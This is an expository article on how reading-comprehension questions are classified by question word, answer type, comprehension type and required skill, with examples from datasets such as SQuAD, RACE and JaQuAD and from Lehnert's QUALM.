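# Question types in reading-comprehension tests, and which types separate people from machines

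## Reading-comprehension tests and the ways to sort their questions

A reading-comprehension test gives a reader a passage of text and some questions about it. Schools give such tests to children, and researchers have given them to computer programs since the 1970s. A reading-comprehension dataset is a collection of these tests, often very large, in a form that a program can work through. Each item consists of a passage, a question, and a reference answer, which the dataset's makers accept as correct. Researchers sort the questions into types, such as questions about quantities or places, and compare scores across types to try to learn what a reader can and cannot do.

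*On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive* (Gardner, Berant and colleagues, 2019) postulates that a person or machine understands a passage if it can correctly answer arbitrary questions about it. The paper treats this ability as sufficient but not necessary for understanding. It argues for testing with questions rather than a formal notation because no existing notation captures the full meaning of a paragraph. It also acknowledges two difficulties. First, nobody can say in advance which questions "arbitrary" should cover, and a list of question types is in effect an attempt to do so. Second, a shortcut may lead to the right answer without the understanding that the question's writer meant to test.

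A short invented passage shows how easily a shortcut arises:

> A ferry leaves port at 9:40 and reaches an island to the north at 11:05. Dara misses it because the bus is late, and takes the next one.

"Who missed the ferry?" is not a fair test of whether the reader followed the story, because Dara is the only person in it. A program that responds to the word "who" by looking for a name will answer correctly. Gardner and colleagues give a similar example, a "what year" question on a passage with only one year in it.

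### Answer formats

Datasets collect answers in three main formats. In the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*; Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), the first large dataset of its kind, every answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of the passage's words. In a multiple-choice dataset the reader picks from a few options, and in a free-text dataset the reader composes the answer. *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Dzendzik, Vogel and Foster, 2021) surveys 60 datasets and adds separate categories for yes/no questions and "cloze" items, where the reader fills a gap in a sentence. A yes/no question is still a choice between two options, and a cloze item may or may not come with a list of candidates.

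The answer format limits what question writers can ask. The answer to "How long did the crossing take?" is 85 minutes, but the ferry passage never states this, so the question could not appear in a dataset whose answers must be spans of the passage. Readers answering in free text have to subtract, while a rough guess is enough when the options are 10 minutes, 85 minutes and six hours. Gardner and colleagues trace most shortcuts to small sets of possible answers. They see choosing a span from a paragraph as multiple choice too, with about 100 options, or many fewer if the program can tell what kind of phrase to look for.

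### Scoring an answer

The usual score for multiple-choice tests is accuracy, the share of questions that the reader answers correctly. With four options per question, random guessing averages 25%.

Span and free-text answers need a scoring rule for near matches to the reference answer. The strict rule, exact match, is the percentage of answers that agree word for word with a reference answer, and Rajpurkar and colleagues ignore only punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Their second measure, token F1, gives partial credit for shared words (tokens), whatever their order. For example, the reference answer to "Why did Dara miss the ferry?" might be "the bus is late", and a program might return "because the bus is late". After "the" is removed from both, the reference has three words and the program's answer has four, of which three match.

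- Precision, the share of the program's words that match, is 3/4.
- Recall, the share of the reference's words that the program found, is 3/3.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 1.5/1.75, or about 0.86.

The same answer scores zero on exact match. If a question has several reference answers, its score is the highest F1 against any of them, and the dataset's score is the average over all questions.

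F1 can also give wrong answers too much credit. If the reference is "an island to the north" and a program writes "an island to the south", two of the three words left after removing articles match, so the program scores 0.67. Word overlap is even less reliable for free-text answers, since two good answers may share hardly any words. For NarrativeQA, a free-text dataset about books and films, Dzendzik and colleagues list human performance of 19.7 out of 100 on BLEU-4, which measures overlap in runs of up to four words. The score is low because people phrase their answers differently, not because they get four-fifths of the questions wrong.

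### The human baseline

A model's score means little without a human baseline, which is people's accuracy on the same questions. The human–machine gap is the human baseline minus the model's accuracy, in percentage points.

The human baseline depends heavily on how it is obtained. Rajpurkar and colleagues gathered at least three answers to each question in the parts of SQuAD that they kept for evaluation, then scored the second answer against the others. On the test set, these second answers reached 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1. Most of the lost points came from disagreement over where a phrase begins or ends. For example, if one person marks "monsoon trough" and another marks "movement of the monsoon trough", the exact match is zero and the F1 is 0.67. The recommended pace was five questions in two minutes. The 77.0% therefore measures how often paid workers in some hurry highlight the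 same words, not the share of questions that people can understand.

Dzendzik and colleagues call a dataset "solved" when a system's score exceeds the reported human performance. On a dataset with a baseline like SQuAD's, a model could do this partly by learning where workers tend to start and end their answers. Human baselines also vary widely among the survey's multiple-choice datasets, from 60.0% for QuAIL (questions on news, fiction, blogs and other texts) to 98.6% for DREAM (questions about dialogues) and 100% for bAbI (artificial stories).

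### From QUALM to SQuAD

Researchers were sorting questions before the datasets existed. *The Process of Question Answering* (Lehnert, 1977) presents a program called QUALM as both software and a theory of how people answer questions. QUALM worked with programs that translated short stories into a language-independent notation for events. These programs filled gaps in a story using "scripts", stored outlines of ordinary occasions such as a restaurant meal. In one story, a thief picks John's pocket on the subway, and John later finds that he cannot pay for his meal at a restaurant. *A Survey of Question Answering in Natural Language Processing* (Wermter and Lehnert, 1990) recounts that QUALM could answer the question "Did anything unusual happen on the subway?" by replying that a thief picked John's pocket, because the subway script recorded what usually happens there.

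Lehnert's program QUALM assigned each question to one of thirteen categories, which determined how it searched its memory. *Towards More Graceful Interaction*, by Cecile Paris, gives an example of each category. "Why did the book fall?" asks for a prior event, while "Why did Mary hit John?" asks for a state of mind, so Lehnert put them in different categories although both begin with "why". Questions with "how" fall into at least four categories: "How was John able to sleep?", "How did you get to school?", "How many Pascal books do you have?" and "How old is your dog?" "Do you have the time?" is classed as a request, since "yes" alone would be a poor reply.

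*Human and Computational Question Answering* (Lehnert, 1977) calls answering questions about a text the "strongest possible demonstration of text comprehension". Lehnert developed a detailed taxonomy of questions but no test. Lance Miller's 1979 review of the book version of *The Process of Question Answering* praised its account of the problems but complained that it contained almost no performance data, not even the complete processing of a single example.

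For *Deep Read* (1999), Hirschman, Light and colleagues bought remedial reading materials for American school grades 3 to 6, with about 60 stories for development and 60 for testing. Each story came with short-answer questions on who, what, when, where and why. Tests for children suited the purpose because they were graded by difficulty and already had questions, answer keys and measures of human performance. The program treated each sentence as an unordered bag of words and returned the one that shared the most words with the question, with some help from name recognition and similar tools. It found the right sentence 30–40% of the time, compared with 4–5% by chance.

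Some of its failures had little to do with understanding either. One question was "What is the name of our national library?" The story gives the name in one sentence ("the Library of Congress was built for all the people") and identifies it as the national library in the next ("it was our national library"). The program could return only one sentence, and the person who prepared one of the answer keys judged that neither was enough alone. That key therefore listed no acceptable sentence, and the program received zero. The same was true for 11% of the test questions, so no program could score above 89% by that key.

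Another line of work began the same year at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of contests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Programs had to find each answer in a large collection of documents rather than in a single passage. NIST's *Question Answering Track*, which describes the 1999 contest, specifies 200 "fact-based, short-answer questions" and up to five ranked replies to each, of at most 50 or 250 bytes. Under the scoring rule in NIST's *Question Answering Collections*, a program earned a third of a point if its first correct reply was ranked third.

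The word "factoid" entered question answering through these contests. The 1999 description does not use it, but by 2001 it had appeared in the title of a contestant's paper, *The Use of External Knowledge of Factoid QA* by Hovy, Hermjakob and Lin (2001). In 2003, according to NIST's *Overview* of that year's contest, the organisers tagged every question in the main task as factoid, list or definition and scored the three groups separately. Reading-comprehension researchers adopted the word. Dzendzik and colleagues report the usual division, in which who, where, what and when questions are factoid and how and why questions are non-factoid.

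Crowdsourcing then made the tests much larger. *MCTest* (Richardson, 2013) contained 2,640 multiple-choice questions about fictional stories. Paid online workers wrote the 660 stories, with four questions per story and four options per question. SQuAD followed three years later with 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles, enough to train the statistical models of the day. SQuAD gave workers about four minutes to write up to five questions on a paragraph, urged them to use their own words, and disabled copying and pasting. Gardner and colleagues think the workers still had an incentive to paraphrase a sentence closely and replace a noun phrase with a question word. Many such questions test whether the reader can find one sentence and identify who did what in it.

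### Four things called "question type"

The history has left the phrase "question type" with at least four meanings.

The question word is *what*, *who*, *when*, *where*, *why*, *how* or *which*, and anyone can identify it by reading the question. A question with none of these words counts as polar (yes/no).

A question's answer type is the kind of thing that answers it, such as a person, a date, a number or a clause. Software can often assign the type, and Rajpurkar and colleagues used software to label the answers in SQuAD this way.

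A question's comprehension type is the kind of understanding that an annotator, a person who labels the data, judges it to require. Sorting questions this way is slower and more open to dispute. For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues hand-sorted only 192 questions by the reasoning they required, and allowed a question to have more than one label.

Answer format, finally, is usually a property of the whole dataset: span, multiple choice or free text.

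The ferry passage yields a question for each of six comprehension types, and one that belongs to two of them.

| Question | Answer | Comprehension type | Question word | Answer type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who missed the ferry? | Dara | Factoid | who | person |
| Why did Dara miss the ferry? | Because the bus was late | Non-factoid | why | clause |
| How many sailings appear in the passage? | Two | Numeric | how | number |
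| On which side of the island does the port lie? | The south | Spatial | which | location |
| Which came first, the ferry's departure or Dara's arrival at the port? | The departure | Temporal | which | event |
| Which follows from the passage: that Dara was not on the ferry that docked at 11:05, or that the bus is often late? | That Dara was not on it | Logical | which | clause |
| How long did the crossing take? | 85 minutes | Numeric and temporal | how | number |

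Three of these questions use "which" but require quite different things of a reader. Questions with different question words can also require the same understanding. "What caused Dara to miss the ferry?" requires the same understanding as the "why" question in the table, yet sorting by question word would make it a factoid question. The opening example in *SQuAD* has the same problem. It is "What causes precipitation to fall?", with the answer "gravity". In the passage, precipitation "falls under gravity", and the reader has to see that "under" introduces a cause here, not a place. The question would be classed as factoid by its question word and as common noun by its answer type, although answering it requires an understanding of cause.

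The answer type also isn't enough to classify a question. Wermter and Lehnert compare "Who gave the capital of the United States its name?" with "Who was the first American President?" Both begin with "who" and have the answer "Washington", but a reader reaches it by connecting Washington to the name of a city in the first question and to an office he held in the second.

The format of the answers also affects which types of question a dataset contains. In the table, only the answers to the "who" and "why" questions can be copied nearly word for word from the passage. If a dataset built on such passages required every answer to be a span of text, it would have plenty of factoid questions and almost no arithmetic, so a high score on it would not show whether a model can do arithmetic.

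"How long did the crossing take?" is awkward to classify for another reason. The reader must recognise 9:40 and 11:05 as the start and end of the crossing, then work out the time between them. A program that treats the times as ordinary numbers will subtract 940 from 1105 and answer 165 minutes instead of 85. It has picked the right times but subtracted them incorrectly, so whoever scores by question type must decide whether to count the error against numeric questions, temporal questions or both.

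## Question words and answer types

A program can sort questions by question word without knowing anything about the passage or the answer. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) used a very simple rule. Their program takes the first wh-word in the question, counting "how" as one, and labels the question polar (yes/no) if there is none. "How long did the crossing take?" is therefore a "how" question, and "Did Dara catch the ferry?" is polar.

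A variant also keeps the two words after the question word, leaving out articles. "How many sailings does the passage mention?" becomes "how many sailings", and "Which of the following is true?" becomes "which of following". Sugawara and colleagues used these longer labels to compare easy and hard questions, and found that "how many" and "which of the following" were more common among the hard ones. The longer labels are more informative, but each covers fewer questions.

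### Two rules that disagree

In their survey of English datasets, Dzendzik and colleagues classified each question by its first word alone. A question that starts with one of 13 verb forms, such as "did", "is" or "can", counts as yes/no. A question that starts with neither one of these nor a question word goes into a category called "other". The table applies both rules to four questions from the survey and one about the ferry.

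| Question | First word only | First wh-word anywhere | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About how much does each box of folders weigh? | other | how | a weight |
| According to the narrator, what may be true about their employer? | other | what | a statement |
| Am I able to claim the new State Pension? | other | polar | yes or no |
| Australians call this animal a jumbuck or a monkey | other | polar | an animal |
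| Was Dara at the port when the ferry left? | yes/no | when | yes or no |

Both rules misclassify some questions. The first-word rule misses question words that come later in the sentence, and its list of verbs omits "am". The other rule wrongly picks "when" as the question word in the ferry question, and it classifies a quiz clue as a yes/no question. By their first word, 22.2% of the survey's distinct questions fall into "other", but only 16.7% contain none of the survey's question words anywhere. Breakdowns by question word are therefore hard to compare unless each paper states its rule.

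### What the datasets ask

Dzendzik and colleagues counted the first words of about 6.8 million questions, leaving out gap-filling items. The last column of the table below adds the usual split into factoid, non-factoid and yes/no questions.

| First word | Share of questions | Usual class |
|---|---|---|
| what | 22.5% | factoid |
| who, whose | 5.9% | factoid |
| where | 2.3% | factoid |
| when | 2.1% | factoid |
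| how | 7.0% | non-factoid |
| why | 1.5% | non-factoid |
| did, is, can and similar | 33.1% | yes/no |
| which | 4.1% | none |
| other | 21.5% | none |

The split leaves out about a quarter of the questions and handles "how" badly. According to the survey's figures for each dataset, roughly two-fifths of the "how" questions begin with "how many", "how much" or "how old". These ask for a number, which is usually a short factoid answer, but the split groups them with questions about causes and processes.

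The totals also depend heavily on a few large datasets. One of them, emrQA, has nearly two million questions about clinical records and supplies about two-thirds of the yes/no questions. Without it, the yes/no share would fall from 33% to about 16%, and "what" would rise to 25%. Smaller datasets can also lean heavily toward certain question words. In DROP, a dataset built around arithmetic, 60.4% of the questions begin with "how many", "how much" or "how old". "Why" opens 34.2% of the questions in Cosmos QA, which uses personal blogs, but only 1.4% of those in SQuAD, which uses Wikipedia. Differences between "why" and "when" questions in pooled datasets may therefore partly reflect differences between blogs and encyclopedia articles.

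### Sorting by the kind of answer

Answer types began as a practical tool for the TREC question-answering contests. Given the question "What Canadian city has the largest population?", a program that knows the answer must be a city can ignore every noun phrase that doesn't name one. Early systems used a few simple rules. "Who" meant a person, "where" meant a location, and for "what" or "which" the program looked at the main noun that followed, here "city". In *Learning Question Classifiers* (2002), Li and Roth pointed out that a change of wording easily defeats such rules. "What is worth seeing in Reims?" asks for locations, but it contains neither "where" nor a noun that shows that the answer is a location.

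Li and Roth replaced the rules with a program that learned from examples. They defined six coarse classes, divided these into 50 fine ones, and labelled about 6,000 questions by hand, including 500 from the 2001 contest that they kept for testing.

| Coarse class | Some of its fine classes | Test questions (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Description | definition, reason, manner | 138 |
| Numeric value | date, count, distance, money | 113 |
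| Entity | animal, colour, food, sport | 94 |
| Location | city, country, mountain | 81 |
| Human | individual, group, title | 65 |
| Abbreviation | abbreviation, expansion | 9 |

These classes don't correspond to the question words. A date is a numeric value whether the question says "when" or "what year". Definition questions, such as "What is a prism?", make up 123 of the 500 questions. Under the usual split, the prism question would count as factoid because it uses "what", although a good answer is a description.

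The program first chose likely coarse classes, then chose among the fine classes inside them. Its top choice matched the human label for 91.0% of the test questions at the coarse level and 84.2% at the fine level. In a longer 2004 version of the paper, Li and Roth reported 92.5% and 89.3% on 1,000 questions.

Some of the remaining errors are arguably not errors, because even choosing an answer type sometimes takes judgement. "What do bats eat?" could belong to food, animal or plant. The 2002 program could return up to five classes for such a question, but the annotators had to choose one. When Li and Roth counted the program as correct if any of its classes matched the human label, the fine-level score rose from 84.2% to 95.0%.

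The classes are still in use. In *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) drew a balanced sample of 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, using a later program that sorts questions into these classes.

For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted the reference answers instead of the questions. Their software first separated out the numbers. It then used grammar to distinguish noun phrases from verb phrases and clauses, and a name recogniser to divide proper nouns into persons, locations and other entities. Common noun phrases were the largest of the ten categories, at 31.8% of answers, while dates made up 8.9% and clauses 3.7%. This method avoids the problem in the bats example, since "insects" is a common noun phrase whatever the question meant. But "common noun phrase" describes an answer's grammar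 and hardly narrows down what the question was about.

### Scores by answer type

The scores in this section come from models from 2016 to 2022 and are outdated. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models for Estimating the Reading Comprehension* (2025) found OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o more accurate than human participants on several reading subtests, and newer models have since overtaken both. The old breakdowns are still useful because they suggest why models scored lower on some types than on others.

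Rajpurkar and colleagues' simple statistical model reached an F1 of 72.1% on dates but only 31.2% on verb phrases. People scored 93.9% and 82.4%, so the gap between people and the model grew from about 22 points to 51. The paper argues that dates and numbers are easier for the model because a passage usually contains only a few plausible ones, and most such answers are a single word. Part of the drop may also come from disagreement over where an answer ends, which is more likely for a verb phrase than for a year.

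*MLQA* (2019) trained models on English alone, then tested them on questions about Wikipedia passages in seven languages. For XLM, the best model overall, "when" questions were the easiest in all seven languages, while "where" questions were hard in most of the languages other than English.

The most detailed example is *JaQuAD* (So, Byun and colleagues, 2022), a Japanese dataset of 39,696 questions on Wikipedia articles. The question writers labelled each question by hand with its answer type (object, person, date or time, location, manner or cause) and the reasoning it required. Others then checked the labels and changed at least one for 1,807 questions, or about 5%.

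The baseline model, a Japanese version of the language model BERT, had an average F1 of 78.9% on the test set. F1 here counts shared characters, since Japanese does not put spaces between words. The model did best on answers that were dates and times, followed by persons, objects and locations. Like Rajpurkar's team, So and colleagues suggest that the model does better when there are few plausible candidate answers.

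Manner accounts for 0.5% of the questions and cause for 1.0%, so the model had roughly 160 and 320 training examples of them, compared with about 6,200 for dates and times. If the test set has the same mix, it contains only about 20 questions on manner and 40 on cause. A low score on either could be due to chance or, as So and colleagues guess, to the shortage of training examples.

The model's scores differed more clearly by type of reasoning. It did best on questions that merely rearrange a sentence of the passage, and worst on those labelled as logical reasoning, where it scored more than 20 points below its average. In one logical example, the passage describes an early parliamentary election in which a landowner's vote was worth two votes from townspeople, 15 from farmers or 45 from workers. The question is whose vote had the least influence, and the answer is the workers'.

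The model's low scores on logical questions may not mean that it could not reason. In *JaQuAD*, So and colleagues define a logical question as one where the reader has to find the answer among several options in the passage, and they attribute the high scores on dates to there being few options. The number of candidates could therefore account for some of the difference between the two types, even if the model reasoned equally well or badly on both. They also report no human baseline, so nobody can tell whether people found the logical questions harder too. The election example would fit just as well under numeric questions, since the reader has to compare quantities.

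The difficulty of a question word varies by dataset. *Multilingual Multi-Aspect Explainability Analyses on Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2021) describes "why" questions as relatively harder than the others in SQuAD, though it counts only 158 of them against 6,073 "what" questions. *QuALITY* (2021), a dataset of long texts, has 832 "why" questions in its easy part and 825 in its hard part, and its measure of difficulty did not vary by question type.

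### Hard cases

Keeping two more words helps with "What caused Dara to miss the ferry?", because "what caused Dara" shows that the question is about a cause. But then somebody has to decide that "what made", "what led to" and "for what reason" belong in the same group, so the method needs human judgement. The wording can also make a question look harder than it is. One of the *JaQuAD* examples asks for the cause of heart disease, and the passage says that oxidised LDL cholesterol is thought to cause it. The reader only has to rearrange the sentence, and the annotators put the question in the easiest category.

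The longer labels work better for "how" because they separate "how did", which is usually about a process, from "how many", which is about a number. *QuALITY* likewise has a separate class for "how" followed by a measurement. But the label "how many" doesn't show whether a reader can copy the number from the passage or has to work it out. If a passage states that 200 people were on the ferry, a reader can copy the answer to "How many people were on the ferry?" Only a question such as "How many sailings does the passage mention?" is numeric in the sense of needing arithmetic, because the reader has to count.

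How a reader finds the answer to "Which of the following is true?" depends on the options. If the correct option is "Dara missed the ferry", the reader can find it almost word for word in the passage. If it is "The crossing took 85 minutes", the reader must subtract, and if it is "The port lies south of the island", the reader must reverse a direction. The question is the same each time, so a rule based only on the question cannot separate these cases. This matters most for exam-style datasets. In ReClor, which draws on admission tests for law and business schools, 56.5% of the questions begin with "which".

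Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2022) argue in *QA Dataset Explosion* that a question word describes the answer and not the process of reaching it, and they propose a taxonomy of skills instead. They add that the question word is a crude guide even to the answer, since the answer to a "what" question can be a colour, a country or a day. Answer types such as Li and Roth's distinguish a colour from a country, but they do not show how the reader reached the answer, since "85 minutes" is a duration whether the reader copied it or calculated it.

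Sorting questions by question word is free, requires no judgement, and gives the same result every time once the rule is fixed. Rogers and colleagues say that applying a finer taxonomy takes expensive expert annotation. Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted 192 questions by the reasoning involved, while Dzendzik and colleagues could count the first words of 6.8 million. Such counts are a good way to discover that a dataset has hardly any "why" questions, but a poor way to find out whether a model understands causes.

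## Comprehension types and where their boundaries lie

To label the kind of understanding a question requires, an annotator has to read the passage and the answer as well as the question. Sugawara and colleagues labeled 980 questions this way in 2022, using seven comprehension types and allowing more than one per question. Paid online workers had written these four-option multiple-choice questions about passages from children's stories, novels, magazine articles, exams and Wikipedia.

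| Type | What the question asks or requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Which option is most, or least, true to the passage | Which of the following is not mentioned in the passage? |
| Factoid | Simply an event or entity in the passage | What helps many fish keep their buoyancy in water? |
| Non-factoid | Why or how: a cause, a process or a character's attitude | How did a major portion of English words enter the English language? |
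| Gestalt/attitude | The passage's summary, theme or conclusion, or its author's attitude | Which of the following is a criticism the author has about Dick Riordan? |
| Numeric | Arithmetic | How old was Mary Shelley when she died? |
| Spatial/temporal | Places and locations, or the order or duration of events | When did it start to rain? |
| Logical | An argument in the passage, or what follows from it | Which statement, if true, would weaken the conclusion of the passage? |

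Factuality and gestalt/attitude questions fall outside the usual list of factoid, non-factoid, numeric, logical, spatial and temporal questions. Gestalt/attitude questions depend on the passage as a whole. Factuality questions exist because of the multiple-choice format. In the example, the reader is given four statements about an earl and his manor, and the answer is the one the passage doesn't mention, that the Earl sold the manor to the village. No stretch of the passage contains that answer, so the question could not appear in a dataset like SQuAD.

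This list puts space and time under one label, while other lists separate them. A low score on spatial/temporal questions therefore cannot show whether a model confuses north with south or before with after.

### One list, several principles

The seven types classify questions by several different criteria. Factoid and non-factoid describe what the question asks for. Numeric and logical describe an operation the reader performs, while spatial/temporal describes a subject matter. Gestalt/attitude is mainly about how much of the passage the reader must consider, and factuality is about what the reader has to do with the answer options.

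A question can belong to more than one type. By these definitions, "How long did the crossing take?" is numeric and spatial/temporal, and it is also factoid because it asks for a fact about an event in the passage.

Only 112 of the 980 questions received more than one label, although such overlaps should be very common, since a question that needs arithmetic must also ask for something and be about something. The word "simply" in the definition of factoid may explain why. Annotators seem to have used factoid only when no more specific type fitted, so they didn't apply it to a question about an event if the question also needed arithmetic. If so, factoid questions are easy partly by definition, because annotators gave many of the harder ones other labels.

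The labelling method also favoured the most obvious type. Sugawara and colleagues first collected telltale words from about 100 questions, such as "reason" for non-factoid, "best summarize" for gestalt/attitude and "if" for logical. They then wrote rules to highlight these words and labelled the remaining questions by hand in about five hours. That is roughly 20 seconds a question if one person did all the labelling, which leaves little time to study a passage. The labels may therefore depend more on the wording of the questions than the definitions suggest, and the researchers themselves call those definitions coarse.

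### Where the types meet

Numeric, spatial/temporal and logical questions were more common among those that were hard for models, so it matters what belongs in each group. The example of a numeric question, "How old was Mary Shelley when she died?", could also be spatial/temporal, because the reader has to work out the time between two dates and the definition of that type includes duration. If the passage gave her age at death, the same question would be factoid.

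The arithmetic isn't demanding either. Shelley lived from August 1797 to February 1851, so she died at 53. The options are that she died in her thirties, at 44, in her fifties, or well into her eighties, so a reader who only subtracts the years and gets 54 would still choose correctly. A model that chose wrongly might have been unable to subtract, or it might have used the wrong dates, since a biography usually contains several.

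The answer options make "When did it start to rain?" a temporal question, though its wording would also suit a factoid question about a single event in a children's story. The options place the start of the rain after Will ate his biscuit and jam, after he heard the thunder, while he was at the store, or on his walk home, so the reader must relate the rain to other events. If the options had been four times of day, the reader might only have needed to find a time in the passage. Even with the existing options, the question would be easy to answer by matching words if the passage included a sentence such as "On the walk home it began to rain."

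Questions about a character's attitude are classed as non-factoid, while questions about the author's attitude are classed as gestalt/attitude. This distinction works for a novel but not for a memoir or a personal blog, where the author is also the main character.

The logical example also overlaps with gestalt/attitude. It asks which statement would weaken the conclusion of a passage about bronze-making in ancient Crete and Greece. Before judging the statements, the reader has to identify the conclusion, which is by definition a gestalt task. A reader who misidentifies the conclusion may get the question wrong despite reasoning correctly from there. Rogers and colleagues similarly note that although the admission-test dataset ReClor is meant to test logical reasoning, many of its questions ask about the structure of an argument, such as identifying claims and conclusions.

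### Thirteen kinds of memory search

The table below lists Lehnert's thirteen categories, which determined how the program QUALM searched its memory, with the examples from Paris. The last column shows where each example would fit best under the 2022 definitions.

| Lehnert's category | Example | Nearest of the seven types |
|---|---|---|
| Causal antecedent | Why did the book fall? | non-factoid |
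| Goal orientation | Why did Mary hit John? | non-factoid |
| Expectational | Why didn't you come last night? | non-factoid |
| Enablement | How was John able to sleep? | non-factoid |
| Instrumental/procedural | How did you get to school? | non-factoid |
| Causal consequent | What did John do after quitting his job? | factoid or temporal |
| Concept completion | What did you eat? | factoid |
| Feature specification | How old is your dog? | factoid or numeric |
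| Quantification | How many Pascal books do you have? | factoid or numeric |
| Verification | Did you eat? | factoid or factuality |
| Disjunctive | Is Data Structures on Mondays or Tuesdays? | factoid or temporal |
| Judgmental | What should I do now? | none |
| Request | Do you have the time? | none |

Five of the categories fit under non-factoid, but they call for different kinds of information. Expectational questions are especially hard to answer because they ask about something that did not happen and so left no trace in memory. QUALM could answer them only when one of its scripts had predicted the event. A model might be good at finding the causes of events but bad at explaining why something failed to happen. Scoring each of Lehnert's categories separately would show this difference, which a single non-factoid score would hide.

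The category can also depend on who is asking. "Do you know what time it is?" is literally a verification question, but a father who says it to a daughter coming home at two in the morning is asking why she is so late. Lehnert described rules that would use knowledge about the questioner but did not implement them. Such rules matter less in a reading test, where the person asking usually knows the answer.

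None of the thirteen categories covers the theme of a text. They also do not distinguish answers the passage states from answers the reader has to infer. "Why did Dara miss the ferry?" counts as a question about a prior event whether the passage says "because the bus was late" or only mentions that the bus arrived at ten.

### Distance from the wording of the passage

*RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) is a dataset of 97,687 four-option questions from English exams for Chinese students aged 12 to 18. It divides questions into classes, from easiest to hardest, by how far the reader must go beyond the words of the passage.

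| Class | How the passage supports the answer | RACE, middle school | RACE, high school | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | The question matches the passage's words exactly | 29.4% | 11.3% | 39.8% |
| Paraphrasing | One sentence gives the answer in other words | 14.8% | 20.6% | 34.3% |
| Single-sentence reasoning | The reader infers the answer from one sentence | 31.3% | 34.1% | 8.6% |
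| Multi-sentence reasoning | The reader combines several sentences | 22.6% | 26.9% | 11.9% |
| Insufficient or ambiguous | The question has no answer or more than one | 1.8% | 7.1% | 5.4% |

Different people labelled the RACE and SQuAD questions, so small differences between the datasets mean little. But the overall contrast is large, with about 59% of RACE questions in the two reasoning classes, compared with about 21% of SQuAD questions. Unlike the other classes, the last one describes a fault in the question, so no amount of skill would help a reader answer it.

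Unlike the 2022 list and Lehnert's categories, these classes show whether a program could find an answer just by searching for the question's words. They do not show what the question is about, since a question about an author's attitude and one about opening hours could both require single-sentence reasoning.

Lai and colleagues obtained the RACE percentages by giving each of 500 questions to two online workers. The workers did best on word matching and worst on the reasoning questions. A model that also does worse on reasoning is therefore following the same pattern as people. Its lower score would show a weakness peculiar to machines only if the human–machine gap were wider on reasoning questions than on word matching.

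Part of the workers' decline may come from the study's setup, because the same people answered and labelled the questions. A worker who missed the sentence containing the answer might get the question wrong and also label it as requiring reasoning. Reasoning questions are also more common in the high-school exams, which have longer passages. The workers scored 69.4% on the high-school exams and 85.1% on the middle-school exams.

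A simple program that looked for overlapping words also did better on word matching than on reasoning. The Stanford Attentive Reader, a neural network that scored 43.3% overall, did not. Lai and colleagues suggest that it was trained on more reasoning questions, and that the options in matching questions may be hard for such a model to tell apart. If all four are colours, for instance, the model represents them with similar sets of numbers.

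They also list five overlapping subdivisions of reasoning, with no figures for each:

- detail reasoning, where the answer is in the passage but matching words will not find it
- whole-picture reasoning, which requires an understanding of the entire story
- passage summarization
- attitude analysis, which covers both the author and the characters
- world knowledge, which requires information from outside the passage.

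One RACE passage shows why whole-picture reasoning differs from matching words. A girl hands a letter back to the mailman and says she cannot afford the postage. Later she explains to a stranger that she had already learned the news from marks on the envelope. The question is why she handed the letter back. One wrong option is that she had no money for the postage, as she told the mailman. The correct option is that she already knew what was in the letter. This would be a non-factoid question under the 2022 definitions, but that label does not show that matching words leads to the wrong answer.

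Lai and colleagues put simple arithmetic under world knowledge. In their example, a park opens at 8 am and closes at 5 pm, and the reader has to say how many hours it is open. Like the question about Mary Shelley's age, this requires subtracting one time from another. A model that could not subtract would score lower on world knowledge in their scheme and on numeric questions in the other.

### Skills and levels of understanding

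Annotators can list everything a reader has to do to answer a question, instead of giving the question a type. In *Evaluation Metrics for Machine Reading Comprehension*, Sugawara, Kido and colleagues (2017) listed 13 prerequisite skills. They objected that most datasets came only with "superficial categories" such as question words and answer types. Four annotators looked at 100 questions from each of six datasets, selected the sentences needed to answer each question, and marked the skills involved. The table shows the results for two of the datasets.

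| Skill | What the reader does | MCTest | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object tracking | Keeps track of several things or the members of a set | 6% | 3% |
| Mathematical reasoning | Works with quantities | 4% | 0% |
| Coreference resolution | Works out what words such as "she" refer to | 49% | 13% |
| Logical reasoning | Handles conditions, negation and words such as "all" | 2% | 0% |
| Analogy | Understands metaphors and similar figures of speech | 0% | 0% |
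| Causal relation | Follows causes marked by words such as "because" | 6% | 0% |
| Spatiotemporal relation | Relates things or events in space or time | 9% | 2% |
| Ellipsis | Fills in what a sentence leaves out | 4% | 3% |
| Bridging | Uses grammar and word meanings, such as synonyms | 26% | 42% |
| Elaboration | Uses general knowledge | 8% | 13% |
| Meta-knowledge | Considers the writer, the reader or the kind of text | 1% | 0% |
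| Schematic clause relation | Follows a sentence with several clauses | 40% | 28% |
| Punctuation | Interprets marks such as dashes and brackets | 1% | 24% |

The most common skills, such as working out what a pronoun refers to, have no counterpart among the seven types of 2022, but they can still determine whether a reader gets a question right. If a passage mentions two women and says "She died in 1851", the reader needs to know which one died before calculating her age. A wrong answer would lower the model's score on numeric questions even if it had only misread the pronoun.

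Answering a question about an easy text can require several skills. In one MCTest story, Sara wants to play on a baseball team, so her father gives her a bat and they go to the park to practise. To answer "Why was Sara practicing?", the reader has to connect the practice with her wish, recognise that "they" means Sara and her father, and understand that the team in the answer is a baseball team. By contrast, one SQuAD question is about a harder text, but its answer is easier to find because the question repeats nearly all of a sentence about church membership and asks for the term that the sentence defines.

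The MCTest questions required an average of 1.56 skills and the SQuAD questions 1.28, and 27% of the SQuAD questions required none. QA4MRE, a set of expert questions about technical documents, averaged 3.25. Sugawara, Kido and colleagues treat the number of skills as a measure of difficulty, but this is an assumption, since doing one long calculation may be harder than working out what three pronouns refer to.

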